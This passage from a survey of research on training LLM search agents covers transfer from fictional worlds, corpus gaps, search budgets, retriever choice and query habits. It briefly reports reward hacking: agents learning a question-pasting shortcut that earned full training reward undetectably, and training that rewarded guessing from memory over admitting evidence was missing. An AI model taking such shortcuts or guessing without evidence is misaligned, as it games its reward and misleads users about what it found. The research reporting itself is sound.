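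The team trained four small open models from 2024 and 2025 (two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini), then tested them in two new fictional worlds, one the same size as the training world and a larger one with 10,000 people. The agents matched their training-world scores at every number of hops in the smaller new world and did slightly worse in the larger one, so they had not just memorized who was related to whom. But this was an easy test of transfer, because the new worlds used the same article templates, relationships and kinds of question.

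The two Qwen models also learned to search more when a question had more hops, and still did so in the new worlds. Llama's number of searches increased at first and then levelled off, while Phi's did not follow the number of hops.

Kabra and colleagues ran a harder test on real documents, using six sets of questions, each with its own corpus. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue draw on Wikipedia from about 2018. FRAMES questions require two to 15 hops through Wikipedia articles from 2023. SynthWorlds-RM uses real names and facts from 2025, and SynthWorlds-SM asks the same questions with invented names. For comparison, the team trained agents on 55,000 real questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with the 2018 Wikipedia as the corpus.

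The table shows F1 scores from one of the two training runs. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer.

| Model | Search training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | SynthWorlds-RM | SynthWorlds-SM | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 40.1 | 30.3 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| | Fictional world | 61.5 | 56.0 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 34.8 | 27.6 |
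| | Real questions | 65.9 | 62.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.2 | 29.1 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| | Fictional world | 62.2 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| | Real questions | 74.1 | 71.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 30.7 |

Fictional training raised the scores of all four models on all six sets. Llama had the largest relative gain, from 3.8 to 27.0 on SynthWorlds-SM. Part of a gain that large probably has little to do with search. A small model may at first fail to use the tool's format or to give its answer in the required form, and any training that fixes this will help on every set.

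The comparison with real training data is more informative, because both groups of agents learned the format. Agents trained on real questions did better on the three older Wikipedia sets, as expected, and slightly better on SynthWorlds-RM. Agents trained on fictional documents did better on SynthWorlds-SM, which is itself fictional, and on FRAMES, the only set of real documents on which fictional training helped the Qwen agents more than real training did.

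Kabra and colleagues attribute such results to memory. An agent that trains on familiar facts can sometimes answer from memory, while an agent in an invented world has to search. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher with real names than with invented ones. This gap grew to 11 points after training on real questions and disappeared after training on fictional ones. But in Phi-4-mini, the gap grew slightly after fictional training, from 7.0 points to 8.4. The number of hops in the training questions may also explain the FRAMES result. The fictional questions have up to seven hops, while HotpotQA questions have two and Natural Questions usually need only one, so the agents trained in the fictional world had more practice with long chains.

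Merging all six corpora into one lowered the average score of the fictionally trained Qwen2.5-7B from 48.4 to 46.5, and that of the model without search training from 25.5 to 23.9. The learned skill therefore carried over to a larger and more confusing corpus, though that corpus still contained only documents that came with the benchmarks' own questions.

In one variant of the fictional world, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading". Some of these attributes were rare, so an agent could often paste the whole question into the search tool and get the right article immediately. The agents learned to do this instead of breaking the question into steps, and their search skill transferred less well to real documents as a result. The shortcut earned full reward in training, so a developer could not have detected it from the training scores.

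*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test on legal documents. Lyngkhoi and colleagues trained a search agent with GRPO on synthesized questions and evaluated it on three legal corpora that it had not seen in training. On held-out material from CUAD, a collection of annotated contracts, exact-match accuracy rose from 60.0% to 69.0%, while searches per question fell from 3.00 to 2.90. The experiment mainly demonstrates AgentTune, the paper's software library for building and training agents, and Lyngkhoi and colleagues note that they scored none of their results with an outside evaluation harness.

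### Training on one Wikipedia and testing on another

Researchers can separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity by training one agent in each of two environments and testing each agent in both. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) did this with two versions of Wikipedia.

Many search agents train on Wiki-18, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that it lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents for questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and added them to make a second version, Wiki-fixed. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 9,000 questions from these three datasets, allowing at most four rounds of searching per question.

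The experiment covers four training methods. The Search-R1 method rewards only the final answer. GiGPO also compares actions the model took in similar situations. IGPO rewards each search that makes the correct answer more likely, and Tree-GRPO compares attempts that share a beginning. Accuracy in the table is the share of the 4,125 test questions for which the model's answer exactly matches the reference.

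| Method | Trained on | Accuracy on Wiki-fixed | Accuracy on Wiki-18 | Searches on Wiki-fixed | Searches on Wiki-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Wiki-fixed | 49.5% | 39.9% | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| | Wiki-18 | 43.7% | 36.2% | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| GiGPO | Wiki-fixed | 47.2% | 37.8% | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| | Wiki-18 | 44.1% | 36.9% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| IGPO | Wiki-fixed | 49.1% | 40.5% | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| | Wiki-18 | 43.7% | 36.4% | 1.67 | 1.71 |
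| Tree-GRPO | Wiki-fixed | 44.6% | 35.6% | 2.07 | 2.08 |
| | Wiki-18 | 42.6% | 35.8% | 1.79 | 1.77 |

Every agent scored 7 to 10 points lower on Wiki-18 than on Wiki-fixed, mostly because Wiki-18 lacks documents that the questions need. For the Search-R1 agent trained on Wiki-fixed, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only from 42.8% to 40.3% on PopQA, whose missing documents the team had not restored in Wiki-fixed.

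Training on Wiki-18 gave no clear advantage even when agents were tested on Wiki-18. With three of the four methods, agents trained on the other corpus scored 0.9 to 4.1 points higher on it. With Tree-GRPO, the two agents were level.

The four cells for each method also give an estimate of how much familiarity itself was worth. Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of an agent trained on corpus $i$ and tested on corpus $j$. The average advantage of testing an agent where it trained is

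$$H=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{11}-a_{21})+(a_{22}-a_{12})\big]$$

If corpus 1 produces better agents, the first difference rises and the second falls by the same amount, so the effect cancels out. The same is true if one corpus is harder to search. In this experiment, $H$ is between 0.7 and 1.1 points for all four methods. Averaged the same way, training on Wiki-fixed instead of Wiki-18 added between 1.0 and 4.8 points, and testing on Wiki-fixed added about 8. Familiarity had the smallest of the three effects for every method except Tree-GRPO. The familiarity effect may be even smaller than $H$ suggests, because a better agent can gain more when the corpus contains the supporting documents.

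However, the two versions of Wikipedia share most of their documents and have the same style, retriever and search tool, so an agent had little to adapt to. Performance could drop much more if an agent moved from Wikipedia to patient records.

The number of searches varied with the agent's training but hardly changed with the test corpus. For example, the IGPO agent trained on Wiki-fixed made three searches per question in both tests, while the one trained on Wiki-18 made about 1.7. None of the agents searched noticeably more when documents were missing. Chance may explain part of the difference between agents, because two IGPO agents from a separate pair of runs averaged 2.20 and 1.63 searches even though both had supporting documents available for every training question.

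### How missing documents reward guessing

Wiki-18 lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The model sometimes knew or guessed the answer anyway, so these questions could still harm training. They would be harmless if every attempt failed, because every advantage would then be zero.

Suppose the newspaper notice about Nora Penhale's cello lessons is missing from the corpus, but two of eight attempts still guess the cello correctly. Each of the two has an advantage of about 1.7. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat their queries, although those queries found nothing, and to stop searching where they stopped. An attempt that kept looking and admitted it could not find the answer has a negative advantage.

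With the Search-R1 method, the model answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once. It got 831 of these right on every attempt, so they had no effect on training. It got the other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, right on only some attempts, so training rewarded those attempts over the rest. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 such questions. Some correct answers may have come from unlabelled pages that happened to contain the fact, but Zhao and colleagues think most came from the model's memory.

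They checked this explanation by removing all 3,321 unanswerable questions and retraining agents on each corpus. On Wiki-fixed, the choice of training corpus then changed the new agents' accuracy by about one point or less. Removing the questions also raised the accuracy of agents trained on Wiki-18 by roughly two to four points, despite a third less training data, so the questions had made the agents worse as well as wasting training time.

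Training mostly did not teach the agents to write better queries. At each step of 2,000 further questions, Zhao and colleagues gave the untrained model the same search history as the trained agent and asked it for the next query. For three of the four training methods, the untrained model's queries found more of the supporting documents than the trained agent's did. With Search-R1, for example, the untrained model's queries found 41.7% and the trained agent's found 37.2%. Only GiGPO clearly improved the queries, raising the share of supporting documents found from 40.0% to 49.6%. Much of the benefit of training probably lies in deciding when to search and how to use the results.

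### A different search budget or tool format

Learned habits can fail badly when the harness changes. Zhao and colleagues trained agents with one limit on the number of search rounds and tested them with others. The table shows the accuracy of agents trained with the Search-R1 and GiGPO methods on Wiki-fixed.

| Method | Limit in training | Accuracy with a limit of 4 | Accuracy with a limit of 8 | Accuracy with a limit of 32 |
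|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 4 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.5% |
| | 8 | 21.0% | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| | 32 | 22.1% | 39.1% | 43.3% |
| GiGPO | 4 | 47.2% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| | 8 | 43.4% | 43.4% | 43.3% |
| | 32 | 42.9% | 41.8% | 42.3% |

The Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of eight normally searched about four times per question. With a limit of four, its accuracy fell by more than half, probably because it often reached the limit before answering. The GiGPO agents rarely searched more than twice, so the lower limit made almost no difference to them.

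Agents trained with a low search limit did not benefit from a higher one. The Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of four made about 1.7 searches even when it could make 32. These question sets seldom need long searches, so the agent may have lost little by stopping early. Stopping that early would hurt its performance on BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-5 searched more than 20 times per question.

The format of the search tool also affected performance. Qwen3-8B had already learned Hermes, a structured format for calling tools, during its general training. With the Search-R1 method, the model reached 49.5% when Zhao and colleagues kept that format, but 42.4% when they had it write its queries between special tags, after the same amount of search training. The familiar format did better in six of the eight comparisons, which covered two models and four methods. Training on 9,000 questions was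 therefore often not enough to make an unfamiliar format work as well as a familiar one.

### From simulated search to the live web

Zhang and colleagues built SearchGym to avoid the cost of live search and the problem of missing documents. It contains about 3,600 documents that a language model wrote about invented people and organizations. For each link between two of these people or organizations, the team generated 15 search queries and kept the link only if at least five found the right document, so the retriever can reach the answer to every training question. The agent has one tool that returns snippets with web addresses and another that opens a page, much as it would on the web.

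Zhang and colleagues compared their SearchGym agent with ASearcher, another agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. ASearcher has one version trained with web search and one trained on local documents. On seven question sets with 2018 Wikipedia as the corpus, the SearchGym agent averaged 58.6%, the web-trained ASearcher 54.6%, and the locally trained version 56.6%.

The simulation-trained system had a relative lead of about 7% over the web-trained version on these seven sets. The lead rises to 10.6% when two tests on the live web, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, are included, so it must have been larger on those two. This is good evidence that skill learned in a fictional world can work on the real web, but weaker evidence that simulation is better than live training, because the two systems were also trained on different questions.

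The benefit depended on the model and the task. The SearchGym agent built on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.5%, 12 points less than the agent built on the base version. On Natural Questions, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 50.5%, while the untrained model scored 55.9% when it was given the results of one search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the trained agent scored 64.6% and the untrained model 34.7%. The trained agent thus seems to carry over an ability to work through several steps, which a single-fact question doesn't need.

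Chen, Faria and colleagues make the strongest claim for simulated training in *DR Tulu 2*, which Ai2 released in December 2026. Their system, DR-Anything, starts with a collection of documents and about 100 or more seeds, such as names or facts. An agent explores the collection from each seed and writes a question and a way to check the answer. The system then predicts what an agent might search for when answering the question, fetches matching pages from the web once and stores them. During training, the agent searches only these stored pages.

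Chen, Faria and colleagues built one environment for general web search, one for financial filings and one for scientific literature. The starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 27.5% in tests on the live web. Training with live search raised this to 35.4%, and training in simulation raised it to 38.2%. They conclude that there is no gap between simulation and reality.

The final model, which has four billion parameters, trained in the three environments one after another. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp and averaged 49.3% across ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent, which is several times larger. The result is impressive for its size, though the best commercial agents score about 90% on BrowseComp.

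However, the simulated corpus resembles the live web by design. Its pages come from the web, and the system chose them by predicting the agent's searches. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen copy of the target environment can replace the original in training, but not that any stored corpus would work equally well. When the team trained on a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia with the same questions, results were worse. Chen, Faria and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which agents trained on local documents did worse on the web than agents trained with live search.

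In the same work, performance kept improving as the team added the science and finance environments, including on benchmarks outside those fields. This is some evidence of broader transfer, though some of the improvement may come from the additional training.

### Changing the retriever

Moving from a stored corpus to the live web changes both the ranking method and the documents. Kabra and colleagues came closer to isolating the retriever by testing the same agents in two set-ups. The set-up from training used the dense retriever e5-base-v2, with ten rounds of searching and a context of 8,192 tokens. The other used a stronger dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with 20 rounds and a context four times as long. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the six question sets.

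| Model | Search training | Training set-up | Stronger set-up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 21.3 | 22.1 | 0.8 |
| | Fictional world | 39.4 | 42.8 | 3.4 |
| | Real questions | 40.7 | 42.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 25.0 | 25.5 | 0.5 |
| | Fictional world | 43.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| | Real questions | 46.3 | 50.7 | 4.4 |

The trained agents gained more from the stronger set-up than the untrained models did, which suggests that training had not tied them closely to e5-base-v2. But the larger budgets may account for some of the gain. The two retrievers are also the same general type, so queries that suit one may well suit the other.

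In *DR Tulu 2*, agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web than agents trained with a stronger dense retriever. A likely reason is that a weak retriever often returns nothing useful at first, so only attempts that keep searching earn a reward. The agent keeps this habit when it moves to a better search engine, just as the agents in the Wikipedia experiment kept making the same number of searches. An agent trained with a strong retriever may have learned to stop early, which makes it more likely to fail when its first web searches don't find the answer.

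So the best training environment isn't necessarily the one with the best search results. But it can't be too poor either, since agents learned to guess when pages were missing from Wiki-18. An agent can still earn reward by searching if a weak retriever ranks the evidence low, but if the corpus lacks the evidence, the agent can earn reward only through luck or memory.

None of these results comes from training a search agent with BM25 and testing it with a dense retriever, or the reverse, while keeping everything else the same. The tool-selection models described earlier made that switch, but to a retriever trained on their own catalogue. In document search, switching between BM25 and a dense retriever could matter more than switching between two dense retrievers, because BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding work best with differently worded queries.

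## How do agents write queries, and which search tools do those queries suit?

Search agents mostly write short strings of keywords, often with phrases in quotation marks. These queries suit BM25 and other retrievers that match individual words, but document length and retriever settings can outweigh this advantage. BM25 therefore came last in one comparison and first in another. Among agents that share a retriever, the more accurate ones seldom repeat a query and usually need fewer rounds of searching, although the evidence covers only six agents.

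### Keywords, quotation marks and operators

*Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the queries that two open models wrote for a BrowseComp-Plus question about a football match. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b searched for *"90+7" attendance 61700* and *"Man United" "4-1" "90+4"*. Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash searched for *"61,888" football match Stockholm Vienna Prague*. The attendance figures look like guesses. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-20b tried to recall matches with an attendance of exactly 61,728 and similar numbers.

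Web search engines treat quotation marks as a request for an exact match. A plain BM25 index usually ignores them and matches the words separately, and a dense retriever turns the whole string into a vector, including the marks. The agents were thus using web search syntax without a web search engine, probably because both models' developers had trained them to search the web.

The same style appears in searches for scientific papers. In one example from *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 used the `site:` operator, which limits a web search to one website, followed by terms such as *knowledge base question answering few-shot transfer GrailQA sketch*. For the same question, DR Tulu, the open agent trained with live search tools, wrote *RetinaQA knowledge base question answering ACL*. Hu and colleagues describe the commercial models' queries as more like structured phrases and DR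 Tulu's as looser strings of keywords.

Commercial chatbots also write compact queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Almost all the chatbots' queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words, compared with the two to four that people traditionally type. Claude sent one query at a time, while the other three often sent several at once.

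Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.44 million requests that outside developers' agents sent to DeepResearchGym's search tool. Queries averaged 7.6 words in fact-seeking sessions and 12.7 in sessions that called for more reasoning. On average, 54% of the new words in a later query had appeared in documents retrieved earlier in the session. In the lighthouse example, *Nora* would be such a word, because the agent first meets it in the biographical note. But the agent didn't necessarily take these words from the documents, since it might have known them already.

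Instructions in the harness can also lead agents to write keyword queries. Hsu and colleagues asked for keywords in Pi-Serini's prompt, so the queries in its runs partly reflect that instruction.

### Five retrievers on passages and whole documents

To find out which retrievers suit these habits, Meng and colleagues ran both open models on BrowseComp-Plus with five retrievers: BM25, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, RepLLaMA (a dense retriever built on Llama 2), ColBERTv2 (an early retriever that uses late interaction), and SPLADE-v3. SPLADE-v3 uses a neural network to weight each word in a text and can also add related words that the text doesn't contain. It then matches queries and documents by these weighted words.

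The team searched both the original documents and a version of them split into about 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words. The search tool returned either five passages or the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. The team ran BM25 with its default parameters.

| Retriever | gpt-oss-20b, passages | gpt-oss-20b, documents | GLM-4.7-Flash, passages | GLM-4.7-Flash, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
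| BM25 | 57.2% | 25.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 52.1% | 48.1% | 46.4% | 43.0% |
| RepLLaMA | 40.6% | 36.3% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 41.7% | 42.1% | 35.7% | 37.4% |

On passages, gpt-oss-20b did best with BM25, while GLM-4.7-Flash did slightly better with SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2 than with BM25. SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2 beat both dense retrievers in every column, although they are far smaller. Meng and colleagues credit their ability to match individual words. The comparison with RepLLaMA supports this explanation, because all three were trained on the same questions and passages (MS MARCO), so different training questions can't explain RepLLaMA's weaker results. But the underlying models also differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of word matching.

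On whole documents, BM25 came last with both models. Meng and colleagues traced the problem to BM25's handling of long documents. The form of the queries can't be the reason, because they were still full of keywords. With gpt-oss-20b, raising $k_1$ to 10 and $b$ to 1 increased accuracy from 25.9% to 50.6%. Keeping the default parameters but indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document raised it to 51.3%. Truncation may also have helped by letting the agent see the text that BM25 had matched.

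With either change, BM25 beat Qwen3-Embedding-8B's 42.1% in the same harness. This comparison is more direct than the Pi-Serini experiments, which included no dense retriever, but it used only one small agent. Meng and colleagues chose $k_1$ and $b$ using all the benchmark's questions, so the tuned score is probably somewhat too high.

A reranker can make up for much of a retriever's weakness. When gpt-oss-20b searched with BM25, using the reranker monoT5-3B to reorder the top 50 passages raised accuracy from 57.2% to 68.9% and reduced searches per question from 31.0 to 27.6. That accuracy nearly matches the 70.1% that GPT-5 scored with Qwen3-Embedding-8B in the original tests. When gpt-oss-20b searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the same reranker raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.9%.

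Two larger rerankers, RankLLaMA-7B and Rank1-7B, did about as well as monoT5-3B. Rank1-7B writes out its reasoning before judging a passage, but keyword queries can mislead it. For the query *"section 4.1" radiation protein 2010*, it treated "radiation protein" as a single term, although the agent had meant the words as two separate clues. It then gave a relevance score of 0.999 to an irrelevant passage about proteins and radiation exposure.

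### Rewriting the queries as questions

Most of these neural retrievers and rerankers were trained on questions in ordinary language. Meng and colleagues therefore had gpt-oss-20b rewrite each of the agent's queries as a question before sending it to the retriever. They gave one version of the rewriter only the query, and the other version the agent's latest reasoning as well.

The rewriter can misinterpret a query without the reasoning. Given only the query *"61,880" football attendance*, it produced "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", a question about the number instead of the match. When it also had the reasoning, it produced "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" The table shows gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the passage corpus.

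| Retriever | Agent's own query | Question from the query alone | Question from the query and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2% | 57.8% | 55.7% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6% | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 41.7% | 40.4% | 45.9% |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B was 15.5 points behind BM25 with the original queries, and the better rewriting recovered 4.2 of those points, about a quarter. For SPLADE-v3, it recovered 4.1 of 5.6 points. BM25's evidence recall fell from 61.6% to 59.3% with one kind of question and to 58.3% with the other.

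In Meng and colleagues' experiments, rewriting agents' queries as questions improved accuracy only when the rewriter also saw the agent's reasoning. Much of the gain may therefore come from the added information and not from the question form. The results don't fully support their conclusion that neural retrievers are severely limited by the mismatch between agents' queries and the questions the retrievers are trained on. Adding the same information as extra keywords would help separate the two effects.

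Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) come close to that test in *AgentIR*. One of their agents was looking for a musician who had produced a track in the back room of a small studio, and searched for *backroom studio early 2010s euphoric*. A dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, matched this query to video-game studios. The agent's reasoning had mentioned a composer, a Grammy and progressive house music, but the retriever received none of this.

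Chen, Ma and colleagues placed the reasoning in front of the unchanged query. They also trained the retriever on 5,238 agent searches and tested each change separately. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Agent | Original retriever | Reasoning added | Retriever trained on agent queries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 48.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 66.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47.6% | 51.3% | 59.2% | 67.0% |
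| GLM-4.7 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% |

Adding the reasoning without turning the query into a question helped two of the three agents, which supports the idea that missing information is part of the problem. Training the retriever on the agents' style of query helped all three, by 7 to 12 points. Adapting the retriever to the queries can therefore be more effective than rewriting the queries for the retriever. However, the retriever may also have learned which kinds of document are useful in a long search, because its training labels came from a language model that knew the full question and its answer.

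It is hard to tell from a single query which retriever will do better. In the code-search tests of *Embeddings vs. Grep*, BM25 beat a dense retriever on 24% of the queries in one set and 21% in another. The researchers tried several classifiers and two language models as judges, but none could identify those queries much better than chance.

### A search for scientific papers

SAGE, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, contains 1,200 questions and about 200,000 papers in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half the questions have one correct paper, which they describe by its publication details, its figures or tables, and the references it shares with another paper. The other half are open-ended requests for relevant literature, with roughly 10 to 18 correct papers each.

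Hu and colleagues replaced DR Tulu's web search with BM25, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct or ReasonIR. The last two are dense retrievers based on language models, and ReasonIR was trained for questions that require reasoning. Each search returned the titles and abstracts of five or ten papers. In the table, the single-paper score is the share of questions for which the correct paper appeared in the agent's answer or citations. The open-ended score is the share of relevant papers found, with extra weight for the two most relevant.

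| Retriever | Single paper, 5 results | Single paper, 10 results | Open-ended, 5 results | Open-ended, 10 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8% | 81.2% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 46.9% | 63.0% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR | 38.7% | 49.3% | 17.3% | 26.2% |

BM25 led on the single-paper questions by 18 to 37 percentage points, depending on the other retriever and the number of results. Hu and colleagues summarise this lead as about 30%, meaning percentage points. But gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct did slightly better than BM25 on the open-ended questions.

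The scoring may have exaggerated BM25's lead, because a question counted as correct if the right paper was anywhere among the references, and DR Tulu gave more references with BM25. With five results per search, it averaged 22.4 references with BM25 and 14.2 with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. With ten results, the averages were closer, at 40.0 and 33.2, but BM25's score was still 18 points higher. So the number of references probably explains only part of the difference in scores.

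### Why BM25 won on SAGE and lost on BrowseComp-Plus

In the first BrowseComp-Plus results, all ten models did better with a dense retriever than with BM25. Query style is unlikely to be the main reason, although Hu and colleagues suggest that agents in that experiment wrote queries in natural language while DR Tulu wrote keywords. The football queries that gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash wrote for a BrowseComp-Plus question are plainly keyword searches.

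Another test by Hu and colleagues also counts against their explanation. Search-R1-32B, which writes natural-language queries, answered 35.0% of the single-paper questions with BM25 and 17.5% with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. On BrowseComp-Plus, it had done better with Qwen3-Embedding-8B than with BM25. It searched fewer than two times per question on both benchmarks, so it had little chance to adapt its query style to the results. The reversal probably comes from differences in the questions, the documents or the retrievers.

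The SAGE questions contain many exact terms. One gives the full titles of two works and asks for a paper that cites both. That paper's reference list will contain the same titles, so BM25 can match them word for word. When Hu and colleagues removed the clues about related papers, DR Tulu's accuracy with BM25 fell by about 25% in relative terms. It fell by 15% when they removed the details of figures and tables, and by 8% when they removed the publication details. BrowseComp-Plus questions tend to describe people and events indirectly, so the agent has to guess many of the exact terms.

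Document length matters too. The SAGE papers average 13,376 tokens, about twice the average that Hu and colleagues report for BrowseComp-Plus. The dense retrievers compressed up to 32,000 tokens of each paper into one vector, so a single title in the reference list barely changes that vector. For BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Embedding-8B embedded only the first 4,096 tokens of each document. This probably helped, because most questions have at least one document that gives the answer near its beginning.

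BM25, by contrast, indexed each whole BrowseComp-Plus document with parameters that correct only weakly for length. Meng and colleagues showed how much this hurt its performance. This may matter less for SAGE, since scientific papers probably vary less in length than web pages. With suitable BM25 settings, the two benchmarks' results conflict much less, at least for gpt-oss-20b.

The dense retrievers also differ, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is the newer one. Running it on SAGE, and running DR Tulu on BrowseComp-Plus with tuned BM25, would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the retrievers and how much from the questions.

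### Repeats, pivots and search volume

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, examined how each query differs from the one before it. They ran six open models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same harness and the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two consecutive queries, their overlap is

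$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A new query is a repeat if the overlap is at least 0.85 and a pivot if it is below 0.25. Anything in between counts as adding or dropping a condition. For example, changing *Penhale Velmouth* to *Penhale Velmouth cello* gives an overlap of two-thirds, so the agent has added a condition. Changing it to *Skerrow lighthouse designer* gives an overlap of zero, so the new query is a pivot.

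The measure compares only words, so changing *cello lessons Velmouth* to *violoncello tuition Velmouth* would count as a pivot, with an overlap of 0.2, although the two queries mean the same thing. Short queries also rarely count as repeats unless they contain exactly the same words, because adding one word to a five-word query lowers the overlap to 0.83.

In the table, a search turn is a step in which the agent sends one or more queries. Recall is the share of gold documents (those that contain the answer) that the agent's searches found.

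| Agent | Accuracy | Recall of gold documents | Search turns | Queries per turn | Pivots | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.0% | 52.0% | 31.8 | 1.00 | 46.6% | 5.0% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 27.7 | 1.00 | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 12.4 | 1.74 | 44.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 19.3 | 1.49 | 55.9% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 27.1 | 1.01 | 70.1% | 0.8% |
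| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 10.6 | 1.87 | 47.5% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues compared these habits with accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s rank on accuracy and its rank on the habit. The value is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For repetition, the squared differences add up to 64, so $\rho$ is −0.83. For the number of search turns it is −0.77. The more accurate agents therefore tended to repeat themselves less and take fewer turns. Pivoting had a weak positive correlation of 0.31, and sending several queries per turn had one of 0.75.

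Six agents are too few to establish any of these relationships. If repetition and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.83 in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For 0.77, the figure is about 10%. Using 830 questions makes each agent's score more precise but doesn't add agents. The models also differ in size and training, either of which could affect both accuracy and search habits.

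To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues compared agents answering the same question. More repetition was associated with a slightly lower chance of finding a gold document, but had no further association with accuracy once they controlled for recall. The link with recall was no longer statistically significant when they also controlled for which agent was searching. Repetition may therefore be mainly a trait of weaker models.

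Finding the evidence mattered far more. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest.

On questions that some agents answered correctly and others didn't, the correct agents made an average of 14 fewer searches. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents search for longer largely because they haven't found what they need, so the negative correlation between search turns and accuracy doesn't mean that searching less would make an agent more accurate.

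Limits in the harness can also strengthen the correlation. Tongyi-DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context was full. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged 73.8 searches and scored only 45.1%, but 354 of its 830 runs reached the 100-step limit and counted as wrong. It must have answered about 79% of the other questions correctly. Liu and colleagues still found a negative relationship among runs that produced an answer, so these limits don't explain the whole correlation.

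Different questions can suit different search styles. One question in the study by Liu and colleagues gave several clues about a place and asked for its official bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one US state after another and correctly identified Idaho and the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India and interpreted the other clues to fit. On another question, GLM 5.1 quickly identified the author of an article and solved the question in 37 searches, while Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches and failed to solve it.

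All six agents used the same retriever, so Liu and colleagues attribute the differences in recall to the agents' queries. But recall in this experiment measures how well the queries suit Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the agents' ranking could change with another retriever even if they searched the same way. For example, an agent that writes mostly names and quoted phrases might rank higher with BM25.

### The same agents on the live web

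Liu and colleagues repeated part of the study with 200 BrowseComp questions and a commercial web search service. Four agents completed the test within budget. GLM 5.1 scored 64.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 61.5%, Tongyi-DeepResearch 42.5% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 30.5%. The live web has no relevance judgments, so the researchers used a language model to assess whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer.

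As on the fixed corpus, the agents that found enough evidence more often were also more accurate. The correlation was 0.99, this time calculated from the values instead of the ranks. Missing evidence again caused most errors, between 68% and 88% depending on the agent. However, the high correlation is less impressive than one based on human labels, because judging that the facts are sufficient is close to judging that the agent can answer the question.

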